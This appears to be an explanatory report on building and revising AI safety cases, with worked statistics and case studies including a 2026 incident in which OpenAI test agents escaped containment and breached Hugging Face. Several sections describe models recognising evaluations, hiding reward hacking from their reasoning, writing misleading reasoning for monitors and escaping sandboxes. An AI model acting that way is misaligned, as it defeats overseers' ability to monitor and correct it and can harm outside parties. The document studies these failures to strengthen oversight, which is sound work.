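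One example is an aircraft that uses a neural network to steer along the runway centreline. One safeguard switches the network off when it misjudges the aircraft's position, and another brakes in an emergency. The switch-off worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, and the approved design had a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of leaving the runway sideways on each taxi operation in wet, dim conditions. In this example, the operators then let the network run longer before switching it off, so that aircraft clear the runway sooner. The switch-off fails four times in the next ten operations, exceeding the limit of two. The estimated chance of an accident rises to 2.4 in 100,000, which still counts as low. If the operators also delay the emergency braking, it rises to 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the approved level.

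An operator who watched only for accidents would probably see nothing wrong. At an accident rate of 24 in 100,000 operations, there is still a 79 per cent chance of completing 1,000 taxi operations without an accident, compared with 98 per cent for the approved design. By contrast, the indicator on the switch-off crossed its limit within ten operations.

A limit based on only ten operations gives early warning, but it would also produce many false alarms, which staff might learn to ignore. Even if the switch-off still worked three-quarters of the time, as in the flight tests, it would have about a 47 per cent chance of failing more than twice in ten operations.

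The example also shows that averaging old and new evidence can make a decline look smaller. Denney and Pai combine the 32 flight tests with the ten later operations and estimate that the switch-off works 71 per cent of the time, but it worked in only six of those ten operations. The flight tests raise the estimate, although they describe the system before the operators altered it. An AI developer that averages this month's test results with last year's would make the same mistake.

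### From a breach to a revised case

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, requires developers to link indicators to claims in the safety case. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, set out the reasoning behind this requirement. Engineers call a safety case that they keep revising from operating data a dynamic safety case. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

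1. Word each important claim so that a measurement could contradict it.
2. Attach an indicator with a limit, and record which version of the system the data come from.
3. Collect the data and compare them with the limit, by program where possible.
4. If the indicator crosses the limit, mark the claim as false and reopen the claims that depend on it.
5. Find the cause.
6. Revise the safety case, restrict the system's use or change the system.

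For vehicles, the restrictions range from a lower speed to grounding the whole fleet.

A hypothetical cyber case using AISI's measurements shows how this could work for AI. A developer claims that its model cannot reliably complete attacks that take an expert ten hours. It sets a limit of five hours on the indicator, and the model scores two hours in a test with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Later the price of computation falls, so the developer reruns the test with 50 million tokens and gets 14 hours. A program marks the claim as false and reopens the larger claim that the model is safe to release without monitoring. Staff find that only the token budget has changed. They could cap what each customer spends on a task, but a customer might split the work between accounts. More likely, the developer has to give up the inability argument.

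The program in this example can find every claim linked to the indicator, but it cannot determine whether five hours was the right limit or find a claim that nobody linked. Under UL 4600, a breach means that the claim is false, but a claim can also be false without one. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose higher-level indicators that check the monitoring process. One detects an accident that no lower-level indicator predicted. Another detects new breaches that arrive before staff have finished analysing the previous ones.

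Little published evidence shows that the full method works in practice. Denney and Pai built a preliminary version into their software, which shows each indicator in green or red beside the part of the safety case it supports. Ratiu and colleagues, some of whom work for Volkswagen companies, called their proposal an initial step and had not yet validated it.

Frontier AI developers already do some of this by hand. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, numbers the claims in its argument about misaligned models. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the report lists ways this could be wrong, such as a sudden change with scale. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", and its September system card attributes the change to how models behaved in recently disclosed incidents during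 cybersecurity evaluations. An indicator with a limit set in advance would have made it easier to see whether Anthropic revised the rating soon enough.

### Warnings before and after harm

A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as crashes or confirmed misuse. A leading indicator measures something that tends to change before the harm, such as how often a vehicle's emergency systems switch on unexpectedly. UL 4600 does not allow a developer to rely on lagging indicators alone.

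Reviewers of AI systems give lagging evidence some weight. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. This record is reasonable supporting evidence, because a model that often caused obvious trouble would probably have done so by then. However, it is weak evidence about rare or hidden sabotage, and it does not apply to a stronger successor.

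A lagging count also misleads more easily when it combines different harms, as total COVID-19 cases did while Delta was spreading. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) rejects "safer than a human driver" as too superficial a standard. A fleet could, for example, cut road deaths overall while killing more pedestrians. An AI company should therefore count each kind of misuse separately and record near misses, such as a dangerous request that the first filter missed but a second caught.

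Average test scores also hide changes in individual skills. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the task set, even though their averages are higher. Conversely, a model can gain the skill that the safety case assumed it lacked while its average hardly changes.

### What a run of failures rules out

Testers often report that a model failed every attempt at a dangerous task. If the true chance of success on each attempt is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that the test leaves open at 95 per cent confidence is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent:

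highest p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 attempts, the formula gives 13.9 per cent. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5 per cent of 20-attempt tests would end without a success. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation.

The developer also has to consider how many times a user can try. With k attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The last column of the table gives this chance for 100 attempts, assuming the highest success rate consistent with the test results.

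| Test attempts, all failed | Highest success rate left open | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 14% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

If testers fail 20 times, a user with 100 attempts could still expect about 14 successes. If they fail 300 times, the user could still have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. To bring that chance down to 5 per cent, the testers need about 58 failed attempts for every attempt the user can make. The true success rate may be zero, but no number of failures can prove that. McFadyen and colleagues ran five attempts per task under each condition, which is enough to compare models across many tasks. But five failures at one task could still occur with a success rate as high as 45 per cent.

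Real attempts are not fully independent. In *CyberGym-E2E*, agents that failed a task once overwhelmingly failed it again when they got no guidance, because they tended to repeat their mistakes. Suppose a model always succeeds at 14 per cent of targets and never at the rest. An attacker who needs to break into one particular company then has a 14 per cent chance, however often they try, but one who will accept any of 100 companies can still expect to break into 14 of them.

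The test is also weaker when attempts are not independent. If repeated attempts at the same task always end the same way, 300 attempts spread over ten tasks provide only as much evidence as ten independent attempts, and ten failures cannot rule out a success rate of 26 per cent. Testing many different tasks is therefore better than repeating a few.

The number of tries a safety case should allow for depends on the harm. Someone attacking software can run a program 100 times overnight and see at once whether it worked. An amateur trying to grow a pathogen uses up time and materials on each attempt and may not know why it failed. The calculation holds only for the conditions of the test, so it does not cover an attacker with a larger budget or better scaffolding than the testers had.

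### Tests that stop measuring

A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory biology, came out in July 2024. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports that by September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 per cent at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79 per cent for human experts. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told the outlet around the start of 2025 that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its model could help make known biological weapons, which bears out his prediction for that danger, though the company still made an inability argument about new ones.

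Harder tests also become too easy as models improve. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time at the longest tasks in its suite of narrow cyber tests, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the suite cannot show how quickly the models' reliability falls on longer work. A developer whose inability argument relied on such a test has lost that evidence, although a near-perfect score does not prove that a model is dangerous. Developers should replace a test before scores reach the top.

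Saturation is easy to see, but a developer may not notice that a model has started to recognise its tests, because the results can look normal or even improve. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to examine transcripts from its automated behaviour audits. In 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the evidence suggested that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figure was 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

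The essay's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43 per cent figure makes good conduct in an audit weaker evidence than it would be from a model that could not tell an audit from ordinary use. Without an estimate of the effect, though, it does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse in ordinary use. A developer can measure the effect by giving a model the same task with and without signs that it is a test. If the model behaves differently, the safety case should rely on the results without the signs.

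### When the indicator improves and behaviour worsens

A developer can also spoil an indicator by training against it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing it as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of reward hacking fell by 61 per cent during training, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was becoming more honest.

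Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, also measures the solutions themselves. Features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

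Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. The model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which supports the idea that the penalty on its reasoning had taught it to stop mentioning them. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any released model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere, though the mechanism probably does. Training rewards a model for whatever lowers the penalty, and leaving something out of its reasoning can be easier than solving the task properly.

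The imagined company's biology case has this weakness too, because it relies partly on the model's written reasoning to detect wrong answers given on purpose. If training ever penalised reasoning about deliberately answering wrongly, the company can conclude very little from not finding any. The head of elicitation should record whether training did this and rely more on whether extra training raises the model's score.

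## What to argue once a test no longer rules the danger out

A developer may find that its test has saturated, that its model recognises the test, or that training has made its indicator unreliable. In each case, the evidence no longer shows whether the model has the dangerous ability. An inability argument then fails because it needs evidence that the ability is absent. The burden of proof lies on whoever calls the system safe, so a developer that cannot rule the ability out should assume the model has it and look for another argument.

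Anthropic explained in May 2025 that its policy required the stronger protections for a model until the company had determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Unfinished testing therefore led to the same protections as a bad result, so the company gained nothing by testing slowly.

No number of failed attempts proves that a model can never succeed, so no inability argument could satisfy the rule if it were taken literally. "Rule out" has to mean something weaker, such as that the model scores below an alert threshold after thorough elicitation. A developer should define the term in writing before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to adjust the definition afterwards.

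### The cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss

The rule makes sense when missing a dangerous model costs far more than a false alarm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that safeguards cost $50 million a year in computing, staff and customers wrongly refused. A dangerous model without safeguards has a 5 per cent chance each year of leading to an attack that costs $100 billion, so the expected cost is $5 billion a year. Safeguards prevent 80 per cent of that. Withholding the model gives up $600 million a year in benefits. The table is in millions of dollars a year.

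| Decision | Cost if the model is harmless | Cost if it is dangerous | Expected cost at a 10% chance of danger | Expected cost at a 60% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 0 | 5,000 | 500 | 3,000 |
| Release with safeguards | 50 | 1,050 | 150 | 650 |
| Withhold the model | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

In this case, safeguards are worth using once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1.25 per cent, so a developer that is 95 per cent sure its model is harmless should still switch them on. Once the chance of danger exceeds 55 per cent, withholding the model is better than releasing it with safeguards, because the safeguards let a fifth of the harm through.

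The result depends heavily on the expected harm. If the yearly chance of an attack were 0.05 per cent instead of 5 per cent, safeguards would save at most $40 million and cost $50 million, so a precautionary rule would be wasteful. The table also combines costs that fall on different people. The company and its customers pay for a false alarm, but the public bears most of the cost of a miss. A company that counted only its own costs would demand much stronger evidence of danger before acting, which is a reason to set the rule in advance.

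### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic applied the rule when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse of a model and theft of its weights. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had judged its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, so Anthropic decided to protect its next leading model whether or not the tests required it.

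Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. It also behaved more worryingly when experts tried to get dangerous help from it, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. These results did not show that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and Anthropic was still investigating when it released the model. Anthropic observed that it takes longer to determine whether a model has reached a threshold as the model gets closer to it.

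The company switched on several protections:

- Classifiers, which are separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons.
- Slower monitoring after the fact, rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, and a process for repairing those weaknesses within days or weeks.
- Exemptions for organisations that Anthropic had vetted, so that legitimate scientists could keep working.
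- More than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

Anthropic expected some false alarms and a moderate increase in computing costs. It said it might remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The rule need not apply to every model. At the same time, Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, which had also improved but had not come close to the threshold, under the older ASL-2 protections.

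The company called its decision on Opus 4 precautionary and said its policy *allowed* a higher standard than it was sure it needed. But the rule, as the company stated it, *required* the higher standard, because the company had not determined that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold. The difference matters for judging the next decision, because a company can skip a voluntary precaution without breaking its policy.

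Once Anthropic could no longer argue that its model lacked the dangerous ability, it needed a different written argument. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the new safeguards meet the ASL-3 standard for misuse. The public version leaves out sensitive details, so outsiders can check only part of the argument. Starting early gave Anthropic more than a year to improve the safeguards before its September 2026 judgement about known biological weapons.

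### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a model that can research a subject online, operate a web browser and run code. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company said it would treat the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

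OpenAI had tested the model with special prompts, scaffolding and extra training, including training to make it answer requests it would normally refuse. It regarded the results as a lower bound, because users might find better methods. But web access could also make scores too high, because the model could find answers online that it might not have been able to work out. Its true ability could have been higher or lower than the tests measured.

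*ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary from the website AI Lab Watch, describes the model's performance as similar to that of earlier models such as o3. OpenAI had not classed o3 as High, so higher scores probably do not explain the change in classification. OpenAI may have made the change because of the new tools, or because it had become less confident that scores at that level were reassuring.

Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusing requests that might be meant to help someone produce a biological weapon, and flagging suspicious requests for expert review. OpenAI also announced always-on classifiers and monitors of the model's reasoning. The AI Lab Watch commentary criticized OpenAI for not saying whether its High security controls were in place, and called the standard for them too vague for an outsider to check. This gap is serious because filters on a company's servers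 don't protect against someone who has stolen the weights.

OpenAI used almost the same words when it classed the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High. By then the decision was becoming routine, which made it easier to repeat but reduced the pressure to find out whether the models were dangerous. A developer that stops investigating once its safeguards are in place will not know how much depends on them.

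### Inability, safeguards, trustworthiness

As models improve, researchers expect developers to move from inability arguments to safeguard arguments, and then to trustworthiness arguments. In a trustworthiness argument, developers claim that the model would not cause the harm, even though it could do so despite the safeguards, because it reliably behaves as they intend.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* traces the order to two 2024 papers, one by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues and one by Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues. It calls safeguard arguments "control" and trustworthiness arguments "alignment".

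Each successive argument needs evidence that is harder to collect. Testers can support an inability argument by showing that the model tries a task and fails. To support a safeguard argument, they have to attack the protections, and a failed attack is weak evidence unless the attackers were skilled. So AISI wants a developer to argue separately that its red team, the people it asks to break the safeguards, was capable and strongly motivated to succeed. A trustworthiness argument needs evidence about what a model would do in situations that testers may be unable to reproduce, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

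AISI wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time. It proposed writing sketches, which set out the evidence a future case would need and assume the results of experiments that nobody has run. A sketch can show in advance which part of the next argument is missing, but a developer cannot use it to justify a release.

Anthropic builds the order into the industry-wide recommendations in version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026. Its threshold for sabotage by misaligned AI covers systems with wide access to sensitive assets and enough skill at subterfuge that serious sabotage is plausible. A case based mostly on the model's limitations may be enough while the risk is "merely plausible", but as the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects a combination of:

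- restrictions on what models can reach, and reviews of the code they write
- tests showing that the models cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, which usually means sabotage that nobody notices
- monitoring of how the company uses its models
- evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive, manipulate or sabotage.

The second item is still an inability argument, but a narrower one, because the model may be able to sabotage a project but not without somebody noticing. The arguments therefore overlap in practice. One model can also need different arguments for different dangers, as Anthropic's September 2026 model did for known and new biological weapons.

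### Safeguards have capability limits too

A developer that moves to a safeguard argument still has a margin to watch. Safeguards work against attackers of a certain strength, and the attackers worth planning for change as the model becomes more useful to them. Anthropic's recommendations show the progression:

| What the model can do | Whom the safeguards should withstand |
|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams, including opportunistic thieves of the weights |
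| Replace the rare experts needed to make new ones | Well-funded and well-staffed groups |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Groups backed by the most powerful states, and the developer's own staff, up to its chief executive |

The ASL-3 security controls of 2025 mainly addressed skilled non-state attackers. If a model reaches the bottom row, the safety case will have expired even if those controls work as designed. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following all the recommendations unless its competitors do the same.

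The results of safeguard tests also depend on the model behind the safeguards. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for weaknesses in its classifiers, which were then guarding Sonnet 3.7. The results were useful evidence about the classifiers, but less useful about how they would work with Opus 4, the combination customers would use. Anthropic then continued the programme with Opus 4, as a developer should whenever it puts a stronger model behind old safeguards.

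Part of Anthropic's reasoning about the safeguards also depends on how capable the model is. The company points out that some methods of getting past safeguards make the model much less capable, and argues that these are unlikely to help an attacker. On the invented biology test, where 60 is the danger line, a method that lowers the model's score by 20 points would reduce a 70 to a harmless 50. A successor that scored 85 would still score 65 after the same loss, so the argument would fail even though the safeguard was no weaker.

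A safeguard argument needs its own validity conditions. The developer should state which model version the red team attacked, what kind of attacker was assumed and how much ability an attacker would lose, and should repeat the attack tests when any of these changes.

### Reusing DeepMind's inability case

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, published in August 2026, describes an attempt to build a new argument around an old one. The team, which included two of the external reviewers of DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented a company called RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in car factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write its product code, and hopes to rely on DeepMind's argument that the model is incapable of harmful scheming.

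The argument fitted the new setting badly. It depended on DeepMind's own oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. RobotCorp also could not tolerate a single death or a loss of more than $10 million, a hundredth of the limit the reviewers had assumed for DeepMind.

The team kept inability as a support for the new case and added two others, physical limits on the robots and checks on the agent's code. They then listed 18 defeaters, 11 of which concerned inability. They concluded there was "a strong case for removing" the inability support and planned to drop it from the next version.

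The team had already withdrawn DeepMind's assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people, because no measurement could prove it false. They replaced it with a quantity that RobotCorp could measure. Testers would plant harmful changes in the code and count how many the checks caught before the code entered a product. The team assumed an adversary that programs at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and knows the whole review process. If the checks missed a harmful change, the robots' hard limits, which software cannot override, might still prevent an injury.

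The new case is also less likely to go out of date unnoticed. It expires after three months and covers only one combination of model version, scaffolding and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can keep proposing code, but RobotCorp will not add it to its products until the checks have passed their tests again.

However, the new case is only a plan. The team did not set how many planted changes the checks must catch, and marked most of the evidence as still to be gathered. They could not justify deploying the agent, so they changed the decision to whether RobotCorp should pay for further work. The plan also assumes that the agent cannot alter the systems that check its code, so it still relies on some claims about what the model cannot do, and somebody has to keep testing them.

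The team expects inability arguments to stop working for the most capable systems, citing the stealth and situational awareness of an OpenAI agent in a security incident involving Hugging Face. A customer could also use a safety case showing that a model is safe in any setting because it is aligned, but the team knew of none. Because the exercise used an invented company, it cannot show how often real customers would face these problems, though any customer without DeepMind's oversight would face the main one.

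### When the next argument is not ready

The rule does not itself provide a new argument. Some AI safety researchers doubt that companies will have one in time for systems that outperform top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. A strong safety case for such a system would have to show that even the most capable states could not steal its weights, and that the system either was not scheming or could not succeed if it were. These researchers think companies are unlikely to show both if such systems arrive within a few years.

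An example shows why ruling out scheming is so demanding. Suppose a developer wants the chance of catastrophe to stay below 0.25 per cent, and favourable evidence has reduced the chance that its model is scheming to 3 per cent. If a scheming model would cause a catastrophe unless stopped, the safeguards must stop it in at least 11 cases out of 12. The developer also needs good evidence that the safeguards are this reliable, even though the model may be more skilled than the people testing them. A developer could therefore reasonably believe that its model is probably safe and still lack the evidence to make this argument.

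One hopeful reply is that AI systems will do much of the missing safety research. Suppose they triple its pace for one year and increase it tenfold the next. Those two years would add as much research as 11 years at the old pace, or five and a half if delays waste half. But nine of the 11 would come from the second year, when the systems doing the research would be capable enough to need a strong safety case. If they were scheming, they might sabotage the work.

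News from inside Anthropic and OpenAI makes the doubt more pressing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

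According to these sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, this affects two arguments, because developers use that reasoning both to monitor models and to judge whether they are trustworthy. The sources are anonymous and the report gives no test results, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. But the people who run such tests would be among the first to know that an argument was failing.

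OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. In these replies, neither company said what safety argument it would wait for before going ahead.

It is better to prepare early, as Anthropic did. It started preparing the ASL-3 safeguards before it knew that a model needed them. In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) then practised the kind of argument it expected to need at a higher threshold for automated AI research. Opus 4 had not reached that threshold, so no decision depended on the report, and the company could invite criticism from an internal team and from METR without delaying a release. Practising early gives a company more time to find out whether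 a convincing argument exists.

Competition makes waiting harder. Anthropic argues in its current policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. If Anthropic clearly leads in highly capable AI, it promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument for safety, but only while that lead lasts. Competition is a serious reason not to pause alone, and some of the researchers who doubt that safety cases will be ready accept it for the more careful companies. But competition does not make a model safer, so a company that goes ahead for this reason should say openly that it has no adequate safety case.

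Mills reports that staff are also discussing whether to keep the strongest models inside the companies. That would prevent misuse by the public, but Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The reason, according to its policy, is that the risk of sabotage is for now greatest inside the major AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety. A company that withholds a model from the public but uses it for research therefore still needs a safety case for that use.

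## How quickly OpenAI responded in 2026 when its estimates proved too low

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

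The decision to leave these tests unmonitored therefore depended on an inability argument, whether or not anyone wrote it down. When the argument stopped being true, OpenAI was poorly equipped to notice, because it had left the monitors off on the basis of that argument.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on staff use of its frontier models and on its most advanced reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It considered these the riskiest activities because they can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. That was a sensible way to ration monitoring, but a test meant to bring out a model's hacking skills can also combine advanced abilities with such access.

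OpenAI had also switched off the production safeguards that protect its released products as part of the testing procedure, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Testers have a good reason to do that, since they cannot tell whether a model is able to do a task if it refuses to try. That reason does not justify leaving the monitors off as well, because monitoring alone does not make a model refuse.

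### The sequence from May to November

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that should be isolated from one another start to communicate | – |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff let the tests continue | 46 |
| 4 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal server | 7 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests | 3 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models reached Hugging Face | 14 |
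| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out critical cyber ability in its Astra model | 17 |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week training pause and plans to rewrite its framework | 11 |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run | 10 |
| 1 September | OpenAI announces that Astra meets the Critical threshold | 4 |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes guidelines for safety cases in training | 27 |
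| 30 November | OpenAI proposes limits that all developers would share | 63 |

Several of the early dates come from Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that want closer oversight of OpenAI. The campaign draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. A team at the company noticed the agents communicating in May but did not understand what it meant. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team also saw models in testing reach the open internet in late May.

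The alert of 27 June was a clearer warning. Responders traced the suspicious activity to the agents, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI later took about a week to realise that its models were behind the intrusion at Hugging Face, and only after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public.

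OpenAI disclosed the breach 70 days after the first known sign and 24 days after the alert. It agrees that acting on earlier signals could have prevented the breach. Not For Private Gain calls the breach foreseeable and avoidable, and quotes an OpenAI employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The observations in May are easier to interpret in hindsight. The June decision is harder to excuse, because by then the responders knew that the activity came from the agents.

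There is little independent evidence about those early weeks. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis therefore starts with events ten days after the alert that staff decided not to act on.

### Astra from suspicion to classification

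Astra was an upcoming model that, according to OpenAI, had no part in the Hugging Face incident. On 6 August, after a few days of evaluations, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of its Preparedness Framework for cyber ability. It said so publicly the next day, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can do either of two things without human help:

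- find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "High", one level below "Critical". It now treated Astra as possibly Critical without waiting for proof. It extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and paused only the internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

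Most of the experts quoted in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) welcomed the announcement. One objected that freely downloadable models already had similar abilities, so restricting legitimate customers would not stop criminals. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks. The company was now relying on improved versions of the same containment.

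On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. For any model at least as capable as Sol, it now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. The new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.

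OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computation used to run the monitored models. Constantin calls that "a fifth of the machine", which overstates the increase, because the percentage excludes computing that needs no monitoring. If half of a company's computing required monitoring, the total would rise by about 10 per cent. That would still be expensive enough to create a strong temptation to exempt any work that seems harmless.

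On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the test's contents had leaked into the training data, so it built a newer test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Outside that test, experts watched it find further flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

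OpenAI also gave evidence that its safeguards had improved. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. The company relies on separate classifiers and later checks to catch the requests that Astra does not refuse.

In simulations based on the July incident, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 per cent of tests when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never did. This is relevant because the test measures the behaviour that caused the incident. But a model could also avoid those targets because it recognised the simulation as a test. OpenAI also said that the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. That is somewhat reassuring about customers' use of its models, but not about internal tests that run without those safeguards.

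OpenAI planned to release Astra soon, but at first only a small group of testers would have access to its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI would then widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. It expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

OpenAI took 25 days to get from announcing its doubts to a classification and a release plan. That was quick compared with the three months that the imagined company in the worked example allowed to decide and install safeguards, a period the company's margin had to cover. Those 25 days were also less risky because OpenAI had held back its largest training run. It had not done this during the 70 days before the disclosure, because the people who saw the warnings did not recognise what they meant.

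### A framework without a standard for its highest level

OpenAI first published the Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025. On 18 August 2026 the company said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release, and to reflect what future models can do. The most urgent gap was that the framework called for a halt to development of Critical models until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met "a Critical standard", but did not define that standard.

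*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, an essay posted before the Astra announcement, calls this condition "completely circular", because the company could follow the process perfectly without outsiders learning what counts as safe enough. The campaign Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI had intended to update the framework before any model became Critical. Astra reached that level before the update, and the campaign believes the company had to improvise.

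OpenAI resumed its largest run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. The framework allowed this if OpenAI had by then specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI described the new controls, which included stronger isolation from the internet and continuous security testing. But without a standard written beforehand, outsiders can't tell whether these controls were adequate or merely the best OpenAI could manage by 28 August.

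OpenAI could have written down earlier what its safeguards had to achieve, such as how often monitors must catch an attempted escape, even though detailed safeguards are hard to design for a model that does not exist yet.

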